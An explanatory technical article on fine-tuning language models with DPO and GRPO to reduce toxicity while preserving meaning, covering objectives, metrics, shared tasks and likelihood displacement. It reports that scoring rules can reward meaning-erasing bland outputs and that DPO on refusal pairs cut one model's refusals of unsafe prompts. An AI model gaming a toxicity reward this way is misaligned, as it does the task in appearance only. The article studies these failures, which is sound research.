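# DPO and GRPO for reducing toxicity in language models while preserving meaning

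## Background: what detoxification means and what the two methods optimise

In research on language models, detoxification means reducing insulting, abusive, hateful or obscene language in a model's output. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) are two ways to do this by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further so that its outputs score better on some measure. The measure is often the probability that a text is toxic, as estimated by a toxicity classifier, a second and usually much smaller model. However, a model's output can become less toxic by losing meaning, which a toxicity score does not measure.

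In practice, "toxic" means whatever a given classifier or annotator labels as toxic, and the labels vary. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) uses Perspective API, a commercial classifier whose definition covers rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments of the kind that drive people out of a discussion. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower definition that covers vulgar or profane language but excludes deep insults and hatred of particular people or groups. Most of the experiments use models of 0.3 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, so their results may not carry over to the largest systems.

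### Rewriting and continuation

In the rewriting task, often called text detoxification, the model must turn a toxic sentence into a non-toxic one with the same meaning. In an English example from Dementieva and colleagues, "What a f**k is this about?" becomes "What is this about?" The rewrite should preserve stance as well as content, so an angry complaint about a politician should still be a complaint about that politician. Annotators therefore tend to edit lightly. The guidelines behind *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) called for as few changes as possible. When Dementieva and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the edits in their English pairs, 60% were rephrasings of the toxic phrase, 27% were deletions and 13% added something new.

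Even human rewrites sometimes change a text's meaning. In *Text Detoxification*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) include an example pair in one of their prompts. The input crudely asks why people vote for things that hurt them, but the "detoxified" version asks why they vote for bad leaders. Because of cases like this, the researchers discarded training pairs whose similarity fell below a threshold.

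Some toxic sentences have no acceptable rewrite. For example, if a sentence consists only of an insult, removing the insult leaves no content to preserve. Dementieva and colleagues collected 3,521 toxic German sentences, of which annotators could detoxify 1,103. Their Chinese annotators had a separate label for toxic text that cannot be rewritten.

In the continuation task, the model receives the beginning of a text and has to continue it without producing abuse. The standard test, from Gehman and colleagues, is a set of 100,000 sentence beginnings taken from web pages. When the researchers sampled 25 continuations of each non-toxic beginning from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, about half of the beginnings led to at least one toxic continuation. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gives a mild example from a 355-million-parameter version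 of GPT-2. Given the single word "Holy", the original model continued with a swear word, but after DPO training it continued with "cow, this is a great book!"

In that case there is no original message to preserve, so researchers check whether the model's general command of language has survived, for instance whether it still assigns high probability to ordinary Wikipedia text. A model can preserve meaning in this sense and completely fail to preserve the meaning of a message it rewrites. Given "You are such a piece of", GPT-2 produced an insult before DPO training. After training, it produced "work", followed by a statement about being a fan of the person's work. This is a successful continuation, but it would fail as a rewrite of the insult because it turns contempt into praise. Good results on continuation are therefore weak evidence about rewriting.

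### Why neither goal is enough alone

The simplest way to keep all of a sentence's meaning is to copy it, but this also keeps all of its toxicity. Dementieva and colleagues included copying as a baseline. Their joint score for English multiplies non-toxicity, similarity to the input and closeness to a human rewrite. Copying scored 0.061, while the human rewrites themselves scored 0.711. Deleting every word on a list of vulgar terms, which requires no language model, scored 0.447.

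The opposite trick is to answer every insult with some pleasant remark about the weather. The toxicity vanishes along with everything the writer meant. Wang (2026), in *AMEND*, points out that a weighted sum of scores can reward this. Take the weights Wang uses to rank candidate rewrites: 0.55 for non-toxicity, 0.30 for similarity and 0.15 for fluency. A fluent, harmless and wholly unrelated sentence gets 0.70. An honest rewrite with perfect fluency, a similarity of 0.9 and half the toxicity still in place gets 0.695. (Wang avoids the problem by rejecting any candidate below a minimum similarity before ranking the rest.)

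It also matters that the same output meets both goals. *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer, 2020) shows this with a deliberately useless system for the related task of changing a sentence's formality. The system copied some inputs unchanged and replaced the others with random sentences in the target style. Averaging style, similarity and fluency separately over the whole test set and then combining the averages gave this system 58.9 out of 100, narrowly above two published systems at 58.7 and 58.5. Combining the three scores for each sentence before averaging gave it 7.3, while the published systems scored 20.0 and 18.6.

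Real detoxification systems also favour either removing toxicity or preserving meaning. On a standard English test set, Yu and colleagues found that 95% of the outputs of DetoxLLM, a 7-billion-parameter rewriter, passed a toxicity classifier, but their average similarity to the inputs was only 59 out of 100. For YOPO, a smaller rewriter, 82% of outputs passed and average similarity was 89.

### The objective both methods start from

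Fine-tuning methods treat the language model as a policy, which is a probability distribution over outputs y given an input x, written π(y | x). Before DPO or GRPO, researchers often use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to give the model a starting ability, training it on example outputs such as human rewrites. They then save a copy as the reference model, π₀, which stays fixed while the policy changes.

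A reward r(x, y) is a number that scores output y for input x. For detoxification, it may be a toxicity classifier's probability that y is harmless, optionally combined with a term for similarity to x. When no reward is available, a preference pair can provide the same kind of information. The pair consists of two outputs for the same input, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

Maximising only the average reward ruins a language model, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, using a reward for inoffensiveness as one of their examples. If a single text has the highest reward, the optimal policy produces that text every time. If several texts tie for the highest reward, the policy can produce only those. A better reward does not solve the problem, because even if the top-scoring text really were the best one,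 nobody would want a model that writes only that.

The remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from the reference model. Both DPO and GRPO start from this objective:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here E is the average over inputs and over the outputs that the policy produces for them. KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) over the same outputs. It is zero when the policy and reference model agree, and grows when the policy favours texts that the reference model would rarely produce. The number β sets the weight of this penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives a second reason for it: a learned reward is accurate only for text like the text it was fitted to, and the penalty keeps the policy's outputs close to such text.

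This objective has an exact solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a short derivation. Fix an input x, and add a multiplier λ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y | x) to zero gives

r(x, y) − β · ( log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + 1 ) + λ = 0

and solving for π(y | x) gives the best policy:

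π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by a factor that rises exponentially with the reward, so an output with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability afterwards. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

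An invented example shows the role of β. Suppose that, given a toxic sentence, the reference model copies it with probability 0.6, writes a faithful clean version with probability 0.3 and writes a bland, unrelated remark with probability 0.1. Suppose also that the reward is a classifier's probability that the output is harmless, which is 0.1 for the copy, 0.9 for the faithful version and 1.0 for the bland remark. The best policy then divides its outputs as follows.

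| β | Toxic copy | Faithful rewrite | Bland remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 31% | 11% |
| 1 | 40% | 44% | 16% |
| 0.1 | under 0.1% | 52% | 48% |
| 0.02 | practically 0% | 2% | 98% |

With a large β the policy hardly changes, and most of the toxicity remains. Lowering β removes the toxic copy first, since its reward is far below the others. The bland remark scores 1.0 and the faithful version 0.9, perhaps because the faithful version still sounds annoyed. Lowering β further magnifies the effect of this small gap until the policy mostly produces the bland remark. At β = 0.02 the gap determines nearly all of the policy's output. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general result that, as β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward outputs among those the reference model supports.

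If the reward is binary, 1 for harmless and 0 for toxic, the same limit is much more attractive in theory, because it is the reference model with its toxic outputs removed and the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that training will reach it. A real network usually cannot represent that distribution exactly. Among the policies it can represent, those with the largest share of acceptable outputs tend to repeat a few safe ones, and a small β gives that share more weight than closeness to the reference model. This prediction is qualitative and does not include the value of β at which the collapse begins.

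The KL penalty does not compare an output's meaning with that of its input. It protects meaning indirectly, to the extent that the reference model already writes faithful rewrites. Najafi, Tavan and Colreavy (2024), in *Marsan at PAN 2024 TextDetox*, relied on this indirect protection when they trained a 7-billion-parameter rewriter. Their reward formula includes a classifier's non-toxicity score and a KL term that ties the policy to the SFT model, but no similarity term. They still reported higher similarity on English after this training than after SFT alone, so a good starting model can help preserve meaning.

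### From PPO to DPO and GRPO

The exact solution is hard to use directly, because computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible output. The older way round this was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Rafailov and colleagues describe as a pipeline of three phases: SFT, then training a separate reward model on human comparisons of outputs, then adjusting the policy with a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO, 2017). PPO samples outputs from the policy during training and limits how far each update can go. It also needs a value model, often as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, which rearranges the exact solution so that Z(x) cancels and the policy can learn from preference pairs with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning loop. GRPO followed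 in 2024 with *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a project on mathematical reasoning. It keeps PPO's sampling and its reward but drops the value model, and judges each output against the average of a group of outputs for the same input. Detoxification research took the methods up in no strict order: Lee and colleagues applied DPO to continuation in 2024, the same year in which Najafi and colleagues used PPO for rewriting, and Yu and colleagues brought GRPO to rewriting in 2025. (Yu and colleagues call their system the first to use reinforcement learning for the task, which overlooks the PPO work.)

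Practitioners do not always keep every part of the shared objective. Standard GRPO includes the KL penalty in its loss (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025), but some recipes for mathematical reasoning, including *AgentMath* (2025), omit it to encourage exploration. Odd wording does not make a mathematical answer wrong, but wording is most of the task in detoxification, for which Yu and colleagues kept the penalty.

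The two methods also learn from different data. DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs collected before training, while GRPO trains on groups of outputs that the policy generates during training and a reward function scores.

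## How toxicity and meaning are measured

Preference pairs and reward functions both require a way to judge which outputs are less toxic and which keep the meaning. People judge this best, but training and testing produce far more outputs than people can read, so researchers mostly use automatic scores. The scores used for rewriting differ from those used for continuation.

### Scores for rewriting

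Evaluations of rewriting usually report three scores between 0 and 1 (STA, SIM and FL) and a joint score, J.

Style transfer accuracy (STA) is the probability that a toxicity classifier assigns to the output being non-toxic. Dementieva and colleagues built their classifier by fine-tuning XLM-R, a multilingual language model, on 2,500 toxic and 2,500 neutral texts per language. Some papers instead report the share of outputs that the classifier labels non-toxic.

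SIM, or content similarity, compares the output with the toxic input. The LaBSE model converts each sentence into a vector (a list of numbers), and sentences with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. SIM is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is 1 when they point the same way.

FL, or fluency, is the score whose definition varies most between papers. Older evaluations used a classifier of grammatical acceptability. Dementieva and colleagues used ChrF, which measures how many short character sequences the output shares with a human rewrite of the same input. More recent evaluations use xCOMET, a neural network for grading machine translations, which scores the output using the input and the human rewrite.

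For n test sentences, with inputs xᵢ and outputs yᵢ, the joint score is

J = (1/n) · Σ STA(yᵢ) · SIM(xᵢ, yᵢ) · FL(yᵢ)

Because no score can exceed 1, the product of a sentence's scores can't exceed its lowest score. A plain average can, as can the weighted sum that Wang warned about. The table gives English results from Dementieva and colleagues, plus the average of the three scores for comparison.

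| Output | STA | SIM | ChrF | Plain average | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the input | 0.090 | 0.999 | 0.670 | 0.586 | 0.061 |
| Input with listed words deleted | 0.662 | 0.956 | 0.691 | 0.770 | 0.447 |
| GPT-4, prompted to reason in steps | 0.985 | 0.682 | 0.454 | 0.707 | 0.326 |
| Human rewrite | 0.864 | 0.820 | 1.000 | 0.895 | 0.711 |

On the plain average, copying comes within 0.13 of GPT-4, although copying removes no toxicity at all. On J, GPT-4 scores five times as high. (J multiplies the scores sentence by sentence, so it differs slightly from the product of the three column averages.)

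Unlike copying, GPT-4 removes nearly all the toxicity, but its output is the least similar to the input. Deletion is closer to copying. It removes words on a list, which has 3,390 entries for English, and leaves the rest of each sentence unchanged. This gives it a SIM of 0.956 but can leave a sentence incomplete. For example, deletion turned "and nobody gave a sh*t" into "and nobody gave a". One of the language models wrote "and nobody cared", which shares fewer words with the input but keeps its meaning.

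Careful human rewrites have a lower SIM than near-copies because SIM compares the output with the whole toxic input, including its profanity and tone. A good rewrite has to change both, and people usually rephrase the offending part instead of cutting it, which moves the vector further than a deletion would. A SIM of 0.82 is normal for good English rewrites, and a value close to 1 often means the system has barely edited the text. A reward that always increases with SIM therefore encourages a model to copy its input.

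The human J of 0.711 also needs careful interpretation, because the human rewrites score 1.000 on ChrF only by being compared with themselves. A small English rewriter trained on human pairs scored 0.807 on STA, 0.868 on SIM and 0.506 on J. Multiplying only the average STA and SIM gives 0.700 for this system and 0.708 for the human rewrites, so nearly all of the gap in J comes from ChrF.

STA scores can also be hard to interpret. In Chinese, the human rewrites averaged only 0.266, while GPT-4's step-by-step outputs averaged 0.716. The classifier may be poor at Chinese, but the rewrites may also be harsh. When the researchers had GPT-4 rate them, 45% fell in the highest toxicity category.

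### How well the scores match human judgement

The human labels for checking these metrics come from a shared task, a competition in which teams run their systems on the same data. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2024) describes how crowdworkers judged the systems' rewrites of 100 toxic sentences in each of nine languages.

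For toxicity, the workers saw the input and the output in random order and chose the more offensive one, or neither. The output scored 1 if they chose the input, 0.5 if they chose neither and 0 if they chose the output. An output that is still abusive, but less so than the input, can therefore score 1. For meaning, the workers answered yes or no to whether the two texts had similar meanings. For fluency, they rated each text separately, and the output scored 1 if it was at least as fluent as the input. This standard is easy to meet because many of the inputs are carelessly written social media posts.

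In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025) used these labels to test the metrics. Their benchmark contains 16,600 pairs of inputs and outputs from 20 systems, in Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Ukrainian. For each metric, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation with the human scores. The correlation is 1 if the metric and the people rank the outputs in the same order, and around 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

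**Fluency.** ChrF did worst, with near-zero correlations with human scores in Arabic, Chinese, English, German and Ukrainian. It penalises any wording that differs from the single human rewrite used as a reference, however natural that wording is. The xCOMET models correlated positively with human scores, ranging from weakly in German and Hindi to moderately in Amharic and Russian.

Part of the problem is that few outputs were disfluent. Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*, assembled 12,279 training examples from these labels and an earlier Russian competition, and only 984 had a negative fluency label. With so few negative labels, even a metric with finely graded scores that ranked every disfluent output below every fluent one would reach a rank correlation of only about 0.47.

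**Meaning.** Protasov and colleagues expected SIM to improve if it also compared the output with the human rewrite. Their version weights similarity to the input at 0.4 and similarity to the human rewrite at 0.6. However, the original SIM agreed best with the human labels in five of the nine languages: Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, German and Hindi. The researchers suggest that annotators may favour outputs that stay close to the source, and they still recommend metrics that use the human rewrite. That may be right, but it overrides the human labels, which were meant to decide which metric is better. ChrF was surprisingly competitive on meaning in Arabic, German and Ukrainian, perhaps because many good rewrites in those languages change only a word or two.

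**Toxicity.** The researchers also proposed a three-way score that compares the classifier's non-toxicity probability for the output with its probabilities for the input and the human rewrite. An output rated more toxic than the input scores 0, one rated at least as non-toxic as the human rewrite scores 1, and anything in between gets partial credit. For example, if the classifier gives the input 0.05, the human rewrite 0.70 and the output 0.75, plain STA is 0.75 but the three-way score is 1, because the output is rated less toxic than the human rewrite.

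This makes the score less dependent on how strict the classifier is, and it does not reward making a text less toxic than a human rewrite. The score agreed with human labels better than plain STA in every language except English, where plain STA did slightly better. That exception matters because so much detoxification research uses English. The three-way score needs a human rewrite for every input, so it can serve as a training reward only where such rewrites exist.

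The original joint score, J, built from plain STA, the original SIM and ChrF, had the lowest correlation with human judgement in all nine languages. Replacing all three parts gave the best results in five languages. In the other four, including English, the best version used only xCOMET and the three-way toxicity score, with no separate similarity term. xCOMET already takes the input into account, so it seems to measure some of what SIM measures.

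**LLM judges.** Another option is to prompt a large language model to grade the outputs. In the benchmark, such judges helped most with toxicity, where the three-way score beat all the general-purpose models only in Chinese and GPT-4.1 mini did well in every language. On meaning, the similarity measure that uses the human rewrite beat the general-purpose models in six of the nine languages. On fluency, Llama 3.3 70B was the best judge in four languages, while xCOMET was clearly ahead in Amharic and Chinese. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may agree with people more closely.

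Protasov and colleagues also fine-tuned a much smaller model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on the human labels. Its toxicity scores had the highest correlation with human labels in five languages, including English, and it did well on meaning in most languages. They trained it on outputs from 14 systems and tested it on outputs from the other six. All 20 systems had rewritten the same 100 sentences per language, so the test inputs also appeared in the training data, and the model may be less accurate on new sentences.

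### The 2025 shared task

The 2025 competition used the revised metrics: the three-way toxicity score, a SIM that includes the human rewrite, and xCOMET for fluency. It extended the task to 15 languages, six of which had no training pairs, and received 26 submissions for the final test.

GemDetox came first on the automatic scores. Dang and D'Elia (2025), in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, describe it as a fine-tuned version of Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google. Its average J was 0.685 in the nine languages with training pairs and 0.643 in the six without, and it led in seven individual languages, among them German, Chinese and French. Its lead was not always large. In the nine languages with training pairs, a baseline left over from the 2024 competition averaged 0.675. (The makers of that baseline had trained it with ORPO, a preference-based method related to DPO.)

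The organisers then rescored the submissions with a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as the LLM judge for toxicity and meaning, but kept xCOMET for fluency. GemDetox fell to third place in both language groups.

| | Nine languages with training pairs | Six languages without |
|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 0.820 | 0.828 |
| MetaDetox | 0.812 | 0.691 |
| GemDetox | 0.798 | 0.720 |
| ReText.Ai | 0.775 | 0.722 |

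The human rewrites took first place in both groups, and only one system overtook GemDetox in each, so its fall is smaller than its rank suggests. Over all 15 languages, GemDetox still averaged 0.767, slightly ahead of MetaDetox at 0.764 and ReText.Ai at 0.754. MetaDetox used no fine-tuning. Its team prompted DeepSeek, a large Chinese model, for several rewrites of each input and chose among them by similarity and toxicity.

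The way GemDetox chose its outputs may explain part of the change. Dang and D'Elia report that the system generated three candidates for each input and kept the one with the highest J, which they calculated using the human rewrite. This favours GemDetox on the automatic J, but the advantage should shrink when a different judge supplies two of the three scores.

The LLM judge is not a neutral standard either. It gave MetaDetox 0.893 in English, against 0.846 for the human rewrites, and in French it gave all three systems in the table 0.860 or higher, against 0.724 for the human rewrites. The systems may have done better there, or the judge may be biased towards text written by other language models. The fluency score is also less reliable than the GemDetox paper suggests. Dang and D'Elia write that xCOMET's correlation with human fluency judgements is nearly perfect, but Protasov and colleagues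 found a much lower correlation. The organisers had no good alternative, since every general-purpose LLM they tried correlated below 0.35 with those judgements.

Dang and D'Elia read 150 outputs per language and found problems that cannot be seen in a single average. Roughly 30% of the Amharic outputs were ungrammatical or had no clear meaning. In French and Italian, the model sometimes replaced an obscene insult with a milder one, such as "idiots".

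The revised metrics can still favour light editing. *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* tests several 2025 and 2026 models on Tatar, one of the languages without training pairs. On the competition's test set, deleting listed words scored a J of 0.579, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.562 and GPT-5 Chat at 0.539. The two language models removed more toxicity but scored much lower on SIM. Both language models beat deletion on a second Tatar test set, scoring 0.660 and 0.642 against 0.585. For this set, the researchers had annotators rewrite toxic social media posts from an existing dataset. Tatoxa came first on both sets, but it picked each output from 180 candidates using a toxicity classifier and LaBSE, the same kinds of model used to calculate STA and SIM.

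Changes to the metrics also make J hard to compare between years. The deletion baseline scored 0.175 in Chinese when Dementieva and colleagues tested it using ChrF, and 0.516 in the 2025 competition. Its English score rose from 0.447 to 0.473. Both increases came from changes in the measurement. However, anyone can download these classifiers and rescore old outputs.

### Scores for continuation

Researchers usually measure toxicity in continuation tasks with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence beginnings by Gehman and colleagues. The model writes several continuations of each beginning, often 25, and Perspective API scores each one for toxicity from 0 to 1. Researchers then report one or both of two measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a beginning's continuations, averaged over all beginnings. Toxicity probability is the share of beginnings with at least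 one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. Both measures rise with the number of continuations, so comparisons are fair only if every model writes the same number per beginning. Other papers use one continuation per beginning and average the scores.

Since none of these numbers reflects quality, researchers also check the model's general command of language, most often with perplexity. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), perplexity is

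PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log π(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) )

where π(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a sharp rise after training is a sign of damage.

Perplexity is only loosely related to meaning. Researchers usually measure it on existing text, such as Wikipedia articles, so it does not depend on what the model writes in response to provocative prompts. A model could learn to answer them all with the same harmless sentence and still predict Wikipedia as well as before. Some papers instead use a second model to measure the perplexity of the continuations, but bland and repetitive text scores well because it is easy to predict.

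Token-overlap F1, which Lee and colleagues used alongside perplexity, compares the model's continuation of an ordinary sentence with the real continuation. Precision P is the share of the model's tokens that appear in the real continuation, recall R is the share of the real continuation's tokens that the model produced, and F1 is 2PR / (P + R). If the real continuation is "The film received mostly positive reviews from critics" and the model changes only "positive" to "negative", it matches seven of eight words and scores 0.875, although it has reversed the meaning. If it writes "Reviewers largely liked it", it scores 0, although the meaning is similar. A stable F1 is therefore some evidence that training has not broken the model, but poor evidence that the model still preserves meaning.

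### The closure of Perspective API

Continuation research has a different problem with toxicity, because it depends on one company's service to measure it. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, has offered Perspective API for free since 2017. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service, including 61 that use it to evaluate language models.

Researchers could never inspect the model behind the service, and Jigsaw retrained it without version numbers or a public log of changes. Hartmann and colleagues recount that Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the same RealToxicityPrompts texts with a later version of the API. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 moved the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number of prompts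 labelled toxic. Rescoring also changed the order of the 37 models in the toxicity section of HELM, a widely used collection of language model tests.

This undermines a common shortcut, in which researchers score their own new method but copy the results for older methods from earlier papers. If the API has become more lenient in the meantime, the new method will look better than it is. Comparisons within a paper are safer, as long as the researchers scored all the outputs at about the same time. Even then, the scores have no natural unit. A score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of readers would object, or that a text is twice as bad as one that scores 0.4. Comparisons between languages are riskier still: Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, in *Toxic Bias*, found that the API rates German text as more toxic than it should. (Its errors on dialect and on implicit abuse matter more when a classifier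 serves as the training reward.)

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will run until 31 December 2026, and the company will not offer direct help with moving to another tool. After that date, nobody will be able to check a published Perspective score or score a new model's continuations on the same scale. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which researchers can use to compare other classifiers with Perspective, but the archive has no scores for text that models have yet to generate.

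To compare a new method with an old one, researchers will therefore have to run both methods' outputs through a different classifier, which is possible only if the earlier researchers saved their outputs or released their models. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with downloadable weights and clear version numbers. They do not think any existing tool is a full replacement. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's datasets and so reflects much of Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the underlying model without renaming it, which would recreate the problem that Pozzobon and colleagues found.

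## How DPO trains a model on pairs of more and less toxic text

In DPO, a toxicity classifier or human annotators mark the better text of each pair before training starts. The loss only compares the two texts, so it can fall even while the better text becomes less likely. What the policy learns about meaning depends largely on how the researchers made the pairs.

### From the exact solution to a loss

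The exact solution of the shared objective gives the best policy for a known reward. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round, to find the reward for which a given policy would be best. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log[ π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + β · log Z(x)

A text's reward is β times the logarithm of a ratio, plus a last term. The ratio is the text's probability under the best policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The last term contains Z(x), which takes too much compute to calculate.

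To remove it, they used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. It assumes that people prefer the chosen text y⁺ to the rejected text y⁻ with probability

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Since Z(x) depends only on the input, β · log Z(x) is the same for both texts and cancels in the subtraction. Putting the policy in training, π, in place of π* leaves the margin:

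m = β · ( log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − log[ π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ] )

The DPO loss is −log σ(m), averaged over the pairs. Calculating it requires only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the two known texts in each pair.

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β · σ(−m) · ( ∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x) )

Each training step moves against this gradient, which raises the chosen text's log-probability and lowers the rejected text's. The factor σ(−m) scales this change. It starts at 0.5, when the policy and the reference model are identical, and shrinks as the margin grows, so the pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly have the most influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this factor.

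β determines how far the policy has to move to reach a given margin. For a margin of 1.2, the two log-ratios must differ by 12 if β is 0.1, but only by 4 if β is 0.3. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, tried values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 when using DPO to train a short prefix that makes a model's output safer. They found the best compromise at 0.3, which halved toxicity at a modest cost in fluency.

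### How the chosen text can become less likely

Suppose that β is 0.1 and compare two possible results of training on the same pair.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the chosen text's log-probability | +2 | −5 |
| Change in the rejected text's log-probability | −10 | −17 |
| Margin | 0.1 × (2 + 10) = 1.2 | 0.1 × (−5 + 17) = 1.2 |
| Loss (0.69 before training) | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Chosen text's probability, relative to the start | 7.4 times as high | 1/148 as high |

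The loss is identical, but in case B the policy has moved away from both texts. If the chosen text was a faithful rewrite, the policy is now less likely to produce it than before training. The lost probability has to go to other texts, and the loss has no term for them. They may be equally good rewrites, or they may be bland remarks about something else. (A fall of 5 is also less dramatic in a long text. Spread over 20 tokens, it lowers each token's probability by about 22%.)

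In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen texts falls during training even as the loss falls. They call it benign if the texts that gain probability are about as good as the chosen text, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for instance because they mean the opposite.

Their simplest experiment trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. A language model has an output vector for each token, and training on such a pair raises the probability of tokens whose vectors point in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. "No" and "Never"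 are similar in meaning, so the subtraction removes much of what they share, and the resulting vector can point towards "Yes".

In longer texts, the chosen text's probability can also fall when the network's internal representations of the chosen and rejected texts are similar, because an update that makes one less likely tends to make the other less likely too. Razin and colleagues measured this similarity with the CHES score (centred hidden embedding similarity), which compares the two texts' summed internal vectors. When they trained on subsets of a general preference dataset, the chosen texts' probability fell more in subsets with higher CHES scores.

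DPO can make a model refuse fewer unsafe prompts, even when the training is meant to make it safer. Razin and colleagues generated two responses to each unsafe prompt, marked refusals as better than compliance, and trained with DPO. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so one refusal became the rejected response. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 74.4% of the training prompts before DPO and 33.4% afterwards.

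A good rewrite usually keeps most of the input's words, so pairs for rewriting may carry the same risk, but word overlap is a poor guide to it. Razin and colleagues found that CHES predicted displacement, while edit distance, which counts differing words, did not. None of their experiments used detoxification pairs, so the size of the problem for those pairs is uncertain.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that in tests on the 410-million-parameter model Pythia, chosen and rejected texts both lost probability while outputs that the model already favoured gained it. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies which found that DPO tends to reduce performance in mathematics and reasoning, where only a few answers are correct. A toxic sentence often has several acceptable rewrites, so some displacement of probability may do no harm. However, far more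 texts are non-toxic than are faithful to the input, so probability may also move to non-toxic texts that change the meaning.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, attribute displacement to the KL penalty. They prove that the same DPO loss also follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the texts in the training pairs. If some text outside the pairs has at least as high a reward, the best policy for that objective gives every text in the pairs at most 1/e (about 37%) of its original probability. So although DPO starts from an objective that penalizes changes across all outputs, its loss does not enforce that penalty on texts outside the pairs.

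### Attempts to prevent displacement

One remedy is to remove the pairs that cause the problem. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, DPO raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Another remedy is to add a supervised fine-tuning term, −λ · log π(y⁺ | x), which increases the loss when the chosen text becomes less probable. With this term, the loss would be 7λ higher in case B than in case A. Adding the term also prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering the pairs raised refusals more.

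A model can get worse at other tasks even when training keeps the chosen texts likely. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, added a term for this purpose when training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on preference pairs about company filings. The chosen texts' probability stayed almost level, and more than 96% of the margin came from making the rejected texts less likely. Accuracy at extracting details from filings hardly changed, but accuracy at sorting queries into five categories fell by 30 percentage points. The training pairs included no examples of either task. Yuan did not train a version without the extra term, so the experiment does not establish what caused the drop.

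Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the DPO loss with a squared error that is smallest when the difference between the two log-ratios equals 1/(2β). This stops the difference from growing without limit, but it does not distinguish between the two cases above. The difference is 12 in both cases and the target at β = 0.1 is 5, so the loss is (12 − 5)² = 49 in both. Razin and colleagues observed displacement with IPO as well.

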